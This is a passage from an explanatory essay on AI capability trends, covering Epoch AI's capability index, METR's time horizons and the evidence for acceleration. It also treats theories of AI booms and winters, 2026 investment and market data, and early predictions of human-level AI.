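where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. With *a* at 0.1 and two invented benchmarks, the formula gives these scores:

| Ability of the model | Easier benchmark (difficulty 130) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% |
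| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

As the index rises from 150 to 170, the score on the easier benchmark rises by only 10 points, while the score on the harder one rises by 46. Anyone who looked only at the easier benchmark would think that progress had slowed. The index can capture the whole gain as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the formula being about right.

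### Timing the tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50% time horizon and bases it on more than a hundred tasks. A three-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take an expert three hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

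The newsletter Understanding AI gives the horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for the reasoning model o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew eighteenfold in under 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every three months or slightly longer. An essay on the same data, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

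When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. Each measure can therefore be used to check the other, although both rely heavily on programming.

### A change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on its index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set a new record, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The errors were smallest with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

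To test this result, the researchers repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamplings of the data. The bent line fit better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of them, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. The speed-up could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could have come between March 2023 and August 2024. A change of pace is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain. The analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. If progress had been accelerating smoothly, the bent line would still have fit better, even though nothing in particular had happened in April 2024.

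Four months later, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures. The measures were the index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. One curve was a straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five were smooth curves that steepen at different rates, including a hyperbola like the one for British warships.

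A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the earlier models only, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, the single straight line fitted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. The pair of separate lines fitted best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for such a restricted setting. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

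On each measure, several of the smooth curves predicted about as well as the separate lines, so the evidence that progress accelerated is much better than the evidence that the acceleration started suddenly. Two lines would support a mild version of the herky-jerky claim, in which a new method changes the pace, while a smooth curve would count against the claim altogether because progress would have sped up gradually.

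### Reasoning models on a line of their own

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the records set by reasoning models rose at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year. The records set by other models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rose 6 points a year. On this reading, progress was steady both before and after the switch to reasoning models.

AI Impacts' method measures the size of the switch in years of progress at the old rate. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the older line stood at about 132.6 and the new one at 137.3. At the old rate of 6.4 points a year, that 4.7-point gap equalled about nine months of progress, far less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity. The faster pace that followed made more difference. The reasoning line gained about 25 points in its first 21 months,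 which would have taken almost four years at the old rate. The superconductors followed a similar pattern, in which only the later new members were remarkable.

The separate lines also suggest why Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Because a bent line cannot jump, fitting one to a record that does jump places the bend too early, so that the line can climb to the new level. The two separate lines cross in February 2024, so a jump in September would be expected to give a bend around the spring.

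The labels are partly circular, however. Epoch AI classed every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the trend line for reasoning models also reflects anything else that sped up progress after February 2025. Developers also changed how they trained and ran their models in the same months, and the fits cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't begin to improve faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. OpenAI held most of the records in between, so its speed-up looked like the whole industry's.

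Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But each rate is calculated from only two models, so it depends a good deal on which two are chosen, and nostalgebraist also calls the data sparse and noisy.

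### A second speed-up?

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The fall to 1.4 fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was partly catching up with a change OpenAI had made earlier.

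Outsiders cannot check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

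Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's central estimate is consistent with that, but the range starts at 1.1, well below the threshold, so the claim remains quite uncertain.

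Anthropic's figures from April 2026 show how much such an estimate can depend on where the bend in the trend is placed. The company scored its models, up to the new Claude Mythos Preview, on a version of the index that included internal benchmarks. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four, but this second estimate is based on a gain over only two months.

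The public index also rose quickly that autumn. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended to that week, gives 168, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between about 164 and 174. The new score was therefore at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend line.

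From Claude Fable 5 in June to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose by about 27 points a year, nearly twice the reasoning line's 14. If that rate lasts, the industry as a whole will have sped up a second time, contrary to nostalgebraist's reading. But the rate is based on only five months, and Bogaart and colleagues stress that the latest score is one data point.

Epoch AI had also changed its method on 4 November, five days before the release. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which gives better-justified ranges and estimates the probability that one model is better than another. For example, it gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, so it explains little of the five-point gain.

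### How release dates make progress look uneven

The index dates a model's ability from its release, although the company may have had the model for months by then. On 1 September 2026 the record was still the one Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June, nearly three points below the extended line. Ten weeks later the record was six points above the line. A few companies' release schedules may account for much of that difference, though a commentator could have announced a slowdown at the first date and a breakthrough at the second.

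A longer pause followed GPT-4's release, with the record rising by only 0.3 points in eleven and a half months. But Anthropic's best score rose by 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024 as the company caught up. A measure that counts only the record leaves out this progress, as it did with aeroplanes before 1919.

To allow for such effects, Epoch AI ran its comparison of eight curves on four versions of the data. One version filled in the days between records along a straight line, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

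### Other weak points

The three measures that showed acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on tasks without a clear right answer may not have sped up as much. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent ones to reduce the effect of selective reporting, but accepts that training for benchmarks may still inflate some scores.

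High scores may also be weak evidence of how well models do ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its staff's jobs. In November it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on such tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, according to its *Our latest work*, although two of them led the index.

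**Saturation.** The formula behind the index never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability. One remedy is to "clip" perfect scores, which means replacing them with a slightly lower score. On the easier benchmark in the table, a replacement score of 99% implies an ability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 69 points above. Results from other benchmarks would lower the estimate, but the choice of replacement score can still matter, as indicated by the title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem is worst for the strongest models, whose scores are used to judge whether progress has just sped up.

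METR is running out of hard tasks too. Its November 2025 estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was just under five hours, but the plausible range ran from under two hours to more than twenty. METR (2026) also found that errors in the human times probably inflate the best models' horizons, and that correcting them might cut those horizons by 30%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. A 30% cut equals only about half a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the recent pace, so it would not remove the long-run trend, but it could easily remove an apparent acceleration between two neighbouring models. By November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

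Data on early models are sparse. Epoch AI accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark results. InstructGPT, a January 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, scored about 105, with a plausible range from 80 to 112. That range is wider than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Leaving out the early models did not substantially change the finding of a speed-up, but it left only about a year of data from before the speed-up.

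METR's record goes back further, to GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of about two seconds, but this series also has a break. When METR (2026) switched to new tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools.

### Before 2019

Epoch AI found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it started its analysis at the end of 2021. Nobody can extend the index to the expert systems of the 1980s, because programs such as XCON, which configured computers, could not attempt any of the questions on a modern benchmark. For the earlier waves, there are only single-task measurements, such as the error rates of speech recognisers. These measurements usually begin when someone decides a task is worth measuring and end when programs do it well.

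Chess has one of the longest records of measured progress in AI. AI Impacts tracked the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years. The period includes the AI winter that began in the late 1980s, so the collapse in interest and funding did not make progress in chess stop and restart. However, chess is a favourable case for finding steady progress, because chess programs could improve just by running on faster computers, while expert systems gained little from them.

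## What drives the booms and slowdowns

Computer chess kept improving through a collapse in funding, so the causes of funding swings may differ from the causes of progress. A full theory of AI's booms and slowdowns has to explain both. Most popular theories began as explanations of a single episode and fit the others less well.

### Methods that run out

According to the S-curve theory, which resembles Rodney Brooks's account of steam power, progress in AI slows because progress with individual methods slows. Researchers make a method's easy gains first, later gains take more work, and progress slows until another method takes over. On a chart, the method's performance looks like a stretched letter S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top.

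Whether the whole field slows depends on how often new methods arrive. Suppose each method eventually adds 100 points to some score, following an S-shaped logistic curve that rises 12.5 points a year at its steepest. If successive methods reach their steepest points ten years apart, the field's pace swings between about 13 and 7 points a year. If they reach them five years apart, the pace stays close to 20 points a year.

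This fits the history of capability fairly well. General search ran into the combinatorial explosion in the 1960s, and expert systems had little commercial use until about 1980. Statistical speech recognition was already improving by the time expert systems stalled, and it kept improving through the 2000s until deep learning overtook it. In 2024, reasoning models arrived just as the gains from pretraining were shrinking, and progress sped up.

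Paper titles at the AAAI conference show researchers moving from one method to the next. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) counted eight titles in 1980 that mentioned experts or expert systems. In 1990 the dominant topic was case-based reasoning, which adapts the solution of an old problem to a similar new one. One title mentioned LLMs in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

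The theory explains funding less well. In 1988 investors could have moved from expert systems to statistical methods, as many researchers did, but most investors left AI altogether. The theory is also hard to use for forecasting, because a method that has reached its limit looks much like one that lacks something it needs to improve. Neural networks, for example, seemed finished around 1970 and again in the 1990s, but progress resumed both times.

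### Old ideas and faster computers

A second theory is that progress depended on better computers. Researchers have a good idea, but the machines are too slow and the data too scarce for it to work on real problems. The demonstrations disappoint, and most people give up. Decades later someone tries the idea again on far better hardware, and it works.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay. He argued that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first, but that general methods that can use more compute, such as search and learning, do better in the long run. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers found it more satisfying to build in their own knowledge.

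Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives a 64-fold increase and the later one about a millionfold.

The revival that began in the 2000s is the best evidence for the theory that computing power drives the booms and slowdowns. AlexNet used ideas from the 1980s in a far larger network. The theory explains the 1960s much less well, since faster computers did little against the combinatorial explosion. It also fails to explain the fall of expert systems, which were short of knowledge and maintenance staff, not computing power.

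Before 2010, the compute used in AI grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, about as fast as chips improved. Since then it has doubled every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. The remaining factor of about 2.6 came largely from companies buying more chips, running them for longer and choosing types that suited neural networks. This takes money, so progress since 2010 has depended much more on investors' enthusiasm than it did in the 1990s, when researchers could wait for ordinary computers to get faster.

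### Promises to a few funders

In Thomas Haigh's account, AI in the 1960s depended on promising a few rich sponsors spectacular success. This suggests that slowdowns may begin when results fall short and a sponsor loses patience. Because there are few other sponsors, one decision to cut funding can damage the whole field.

The early record fits well with an explanation based on government funding. *AI winter* lists seven setbacks between 1966 and 1988, and four of them involved cuts or frustration at DARPA or cuts by the British government. That explanation is less helpful for the 1980s, when hundreds of companies bought expert systems with their own money. But many of these companies had copied one another, so they could also stop buying at the same time.

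In the 2000s the publicly funded Semantic Web also fell short of its promises, but no collapse like that of the late 1980s followed. One likely reason is that search engines, telephone companies and banks were already paying for useful AI under other names. Large promises seem to be most dangerous to a field when almost all of its money comes from people who believed them.

### Four mistakes about intelligence

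Mitchell looks for the cause in how people think about intelligence. She describes four fallacies that lead researchers, journalists and investors to expect too much:

- **Narrow skill is a step towards general intelligence.** This is the first-step fallacy that Hubert Dreyfus criticised in the 1960s. IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems".
- **What is easy for people is easy for machines.** The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers find intelligence tests easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He explained that people are unaware of how much work evolution has put into seeing and walking.
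- **A program does what its name suggests.** Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that a researcher who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead others and himself. He proposed calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood. Mitchell extends the point to benchmarks named after skills such as reading comprehension, which test only a limited version of the skill.
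- **Intelligence needs no body.** Most AI research treats the mind as something that processes information and could in principle run on any computer.

These mistakes lead people to set timetables that are too short. Money follows the timetables, and it leaves when the dates pass.

Such mistakes were common in the 1960s. In the 1980s, buyers of expert systems mostly wanted a narrow job done and did not expect general intelligence, but the engineers who interviewed specialists underestimated common sense. In the 2000s, machine-learning researchers promised less and often avoided the name AI, and that decade had no comparable crash. Today's models prove famous theorems while robots fail at most household tasks, much as Moravec would have expected. But skill at one task is now a better guide to skill at others than it was in Samuel's time, because a single LLM can write programs, prove theorems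 and hold a conversation.

The theory's main weakness is that it cannot explain when booms start and end. People seem to have been making these mistakes since at least the 1950s, so the mistakes alone cannot explain why funding rose sharply around 1983 and fell sharply around 1987. At most, the theory explains why expectations are too high once a boom is under way. It also does not explain the opposite error, common before ChatGPT, of underestimating how good AI would soon be.

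### Hendler's three conditions

The computer scientist James Hendler attributed the timing of the 1980s AI winter to a combination of three conditions, which Wilson (2025) summarises in *NLP Meets the World*. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) asked whether another winter was coming and answered, "Not if we take action now."

Government funding in the United States fell in the 1970s. Projects already approved continued, so the damage appeared five to ten years later. Meanwhile, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress. This left the field with fewer successes to point to. Then hardware became much cheaper, which disrupted a research community organized around scarce machines.

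Hendler's explanation is strongest on cheap hardware, since ordinary workstations did destroy the market for Lisp machines. His claim that funding cuts had a delayed effect is doubtful. DARPA started its billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, between the cuts and the slowdown they supposedly caused, and Nilsson recalled that overall funding had held up in the 1970s. Hendler also supports his point about American cuts by quoting the Lighthill report, which was British.

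Hendler's conditions fit other periods poorly. American machine translation lost its funding in 1966 without a fall in hardware prices to cause it. In the 2000s, cheap graphics processors helped to revive neural networks, the opposite of the effect Hendler described. AI's successes also often went unrecognised in that decade, a pattern known as the AI effect, but no winter followed.

Wilson thinks judging whether the conditions exist today is too subjective for a firm answer. Companies now pay for most of the expensive work, so a modern version of Hendler's first condition would have to be about their budgets. Senator points out that small manufacturers once built Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, while some of the world's richest companies now make AI chips.

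### The hype cycle and the thirty-year cycle

Gartner, a market research company, has published a simpler account since 1995. In its "hype cycle", a breakthrough sets off publicity, expectations climb to a peak, and disappointment sends them into a trough. They recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for, and reach a plateau of productive use. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) used the curve to describe the expert-systems boom and the crash that followed. Senator placed generative AI just short of the curve's peak.

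The curve describes the 1980s reasonably well, although expert systems never regained their old prominence. Database companies built the useful parts, such as rule processing, into their own products. Neural networks fit the curve poorly because they had peaks of excitement around 1958, in the late 1980s and after 2012.

Technologies in general do not follow the curve reliably either. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Some technologies become common without a crash.

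Stringham (2026), a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, argues in the opinion article *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that each AI tool is at its own stage of the hype cycle. That may be true, but it makes the hype cycle even harder to test, because any mixture of enthusiasm and disappointment then fits the curve and it no longer predicts anything.

Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, proposed a fixed 30-year cycle. He found three periods in which dramatic early success was followed by philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty. His dates are 1958, when the Perceptron and the Logic Theorist were new; 1988, when Dreyfus and his brother criticised symbolic AI and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the revived neural networks; and 2018, when critics questioned deep learning.

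Three dates give only two gaps, which is far too few to establish a period. A middle date chosen at random between 1958 and 2018 would fall within three years of the midpoint about 10% of the time. The chance of finding a neat pattern is higher than that, because each wave lasted years and Chauvet could choose which publication represented it. Replacing 1958 with 1965, when Dreyfus's first major critique appeared, makes the gaps 23 and 30 years.

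Chauvet also picked the year he was writing as his third date, before anyone could know what would follow. GPT-2 came out a few months later and GPT-3 the next year, so the expected stagnation did not arrive. Even if the cycle were real, it would describe what critics write, and funding fell at quite different times.

### Where the money has gone since 2023

The best long record of AI investment comes from a Chinese research group, Dongcha Beating. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew", 2026) presents the group's database, which covers fifteen waves of enthusiasm since 1956 and includes 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 239 public promises with target years.

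The group found that investors usually pull out of particular areas of AI rather than the whole field. Worldwide private investment in AI fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion, then reached $344.7 billion in 2025. Some areas fell much further. Investment in office automation and other AI for businesses dropped by 86% after 2021, in medical AI by 75%, and in computer vision by 67% after its 2020 peak. According to the group, money and people left AI at the same time only once, in the late 1980s, when attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

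Several themes have also come back. The amounts in this table are in 2025 dollars.

| Theme | Earlier low | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI models | $1.1 billion (2022) | $294.2 billion |
| Self-driving vehicles | $1.7 billion (2023) | $18.7 billion |
| AI chips | $0.9 billion (2023) | $15.4 billion |
| Drug discovery | $0.1 billion (2022) | $8.9 billion |

When investment returns to a field after a slowdown, it tends to go to fewer companies. Cruise, the best-funded self-driving company from 2016 to 2021, received 23% of the field's investment in that period, while Waymo received 68% from 2024 to 2026. Cruise lost more than $10 billion and did not survive as an independent company. Investors in the second wave had a much better idea of which companies to back.

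The group also combined five signs of enthusiasm into a "temperature" for each year from 2016 to 2026. The score was 2.43 for 2026, 1.01 for 2025 and −0.13 for 2021, which people often call the peak of the last bubble. 2026 remained the hottest year whichever of the five signs the group left out. AI took 82.7% of American venture capital in 2026, up from 35.3% in 2021, and the typical wait between a company's funding rounds fell from fifteen months to seven.

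ChatGPT's release in late 2022 hardly changed the time between companies' funding rounds. The large change came in 2025, when government investment funds, cloud companies and chipmakers began investing tens of billions of dollars at a time. This is good evidence that a technical advance and a funding boom can be years apart. The exact size of the change is less certain, because if the group dated each gap by the round that began it, recent gaps will look too short. The data would leave out companies still waiting for their next round.

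The most quoted finding is that only about 10% of dated promises came true on time. The group reports outcomes for 124 of the 239 promises, of which 13 were kept on time, five were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 have not been kept so far. The 13 are about 10% of those 124 but only 5% of the full list. The list is also weighted towards Elon Musk, who made 78 of the promises, and self-driving vehicles, the subject of 95. The group suggests that something promised in three years may take ten or more, but it bases this on promises that are still unkept, which leaves out those kept on time.

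The funding figures have limits too. The group drew its companies from industry rankings, stock exchange listings and archives of failed companies, which favours well-known firms. Data on early waves are thin, as the database has only 25 companies that closed or were sold before 2009. The worldwide investment series puts China's share of private AI investment at 3.6% in 2025, but it mostly leaves out Chinese state and local funds, which have become important. Since the temperature was scaled to 2016–2026, it can't show whether the present boom is hotter than the one in the 1980s.

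### Who pays, and what they get back

Venture capital is no longer the main source of money for the boom. In the same study, 虎嗅网 puts capital spending by four technology giants at 2.44% of American GDP, and AI-related bond issuance at more than $680 billion. American investment in information equipment and software has reached 5.37% of GDP, above its peak in the dot-com boom of 2000.

This is partly a return to the 1960s, with a few large sponsors whose decisions affect everyone in the field. Unlike ARPA, the giants have profitable businesses that need computers, so they can use or rent out much of what they build. Debt adds a new danger because borrowers have to repay it even if the promised sales come late.

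OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic, the other leading independent laboratory. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and that its quarterly operating loss reached $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) ("OpenAI is trapped in growth") puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. If the losses are for the same quarter, OpenAI had costs of about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic about $1.03.

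OpenAI's sales had also stopped growing. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the cool reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on release day that the model was very intelligent but admitted that the company still had a lot of work to do to make it easy to use. So a more capable model does not guarantee more revenue, even within one company.

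Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current annual revenue. OpenAI could meet these commitments only if its revenue grew very quickly or investors kept funding it, which makes the company the clearest current example of investment running well ahead of results.

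### The flotation and the sell-off

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation in history. The next day its shares fell 8.5% to $88.91, still above the offer price of $83. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 14% that day and were 47.5% below their 6 October record, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

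Doubts about AI spending were one cause. In a Bank of America survey that month, fund managers who said companies were investing too much outnumbered those who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points, and 52% expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. Credit was also tightening, and Nvidia faced a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a reported investigation of its accounts. AI shares had already dropped earlier in the month after voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia's share price is therefore a poor measure of what investors thought of AI.

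Huang returned to his post on 23 November, and American shares had their best day since April 2025, but the market was still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By 1 December Nvidia was about 34% below its record (The Korea Times, 2026), so its shares had regained about a quarter of their value since 20 November.

Demand for chips did not fall in the same way. Just before the worst of the sell-off, Nvidia reported what Bomey calls runaway demand and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. The threats to supply were mostly political. Limits imposed by voters on data centres could leave companies with nowhere to put new chips, and both parties in Congress were scrutinising export rules.

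A sharp fall in share prices is not yet an AI winter. In the same week that investors sold Nvidia, they bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic. A winter would show up later, as cancelled data centres, failed funding rounds and smaller research budgets.

### More compute or better methods

How much a winter would affect capability depends on what has been driving progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reported the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, which gave companies their main reason to spend more on compute. He now emphasised algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training a model with the same compute.

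Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Training after pretraining evidently accounts for much of a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

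Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that this is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms but still called compute an important foundation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations to train").

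Some of the progress that appears to come from better algorithms comes from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the published methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest size they tried, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used only easy benchmarks and at most 10^19 operations per model, far fewer than the largest models use, so the split could be different for those models.

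Some techniques save little computation in a small model and a great deal in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. A company that could no longer afford large training runs would lose most of the benefit of such a design, even though the design counts as algorithmic progress.

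Sutton's lesson is therefore only partly right. The most successful methods have been general ones that can use a lot of compute, as he predicted. But much of companies' recent progress has come from finding better uses for compute and better text to train on, which requires skilled people as well as chips.

### Whether capability could rise while funding falls

This happened in the 1990s, but that decade's speech recognisers and cheque readers ran on modest computers, and telephone companies and banks readily paid for these systems. Today's most capable models need far more expensive machines.

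The same split appeared on a small scale on 20 November 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell 14%, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid gains in the abilities most useful for AI research. This is only weak evidence about the effects of a real funding crash, because companies had paid for those advances months earlier. Funding cuts in 2027 might not affect released models until 2028.

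A formula for research progress gives a rough idea of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If a company's research compute halves and its labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or about 73% of the old pace. If AI also doubles the effective labour, the pace is 2^0.55 × 0.5^0.45, or about 107% of what it was. On these numbers, a company could lose half its research compute and still improve its methods as fast as before.

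The exponents are only assumptions, and the formula covers progress from better methods but not from larger training runs. In the formula, labour and compute can also replace each other at any scale, which is doubtful when researchers have more ideas than they can test. Still, it suggests that a moderate fall in funding would slow progress rather than stop it. A deep fall, in which companies cancelled their largest training runs and laid off researchers, could slow it a great deal.

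The effect would also differ between companies. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion in its latest round, after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If investors stopped funding it, it would have to cut research quickly. Google can pay for its models from the profits of its other businesses, and Chinese laboratories can draw on state funds. A crash could therefore ruin one leading laboratory while others kept improving their models.

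## Predictions of human-level AI from 1957 to 2012

Some of the promises that attracted money to AI in the 1950s and 1960s included dates, so anyone can now check them. The boldest were about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Few forecasters used that phrase, and their predictions were often vaguer or more limited than the versions that became famous.

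### Simon's predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh to operations researchers, who use mathematics to solve problems such as scheduling a factory. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and a journal printed it the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the four predictions he made for the next ten years:

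- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
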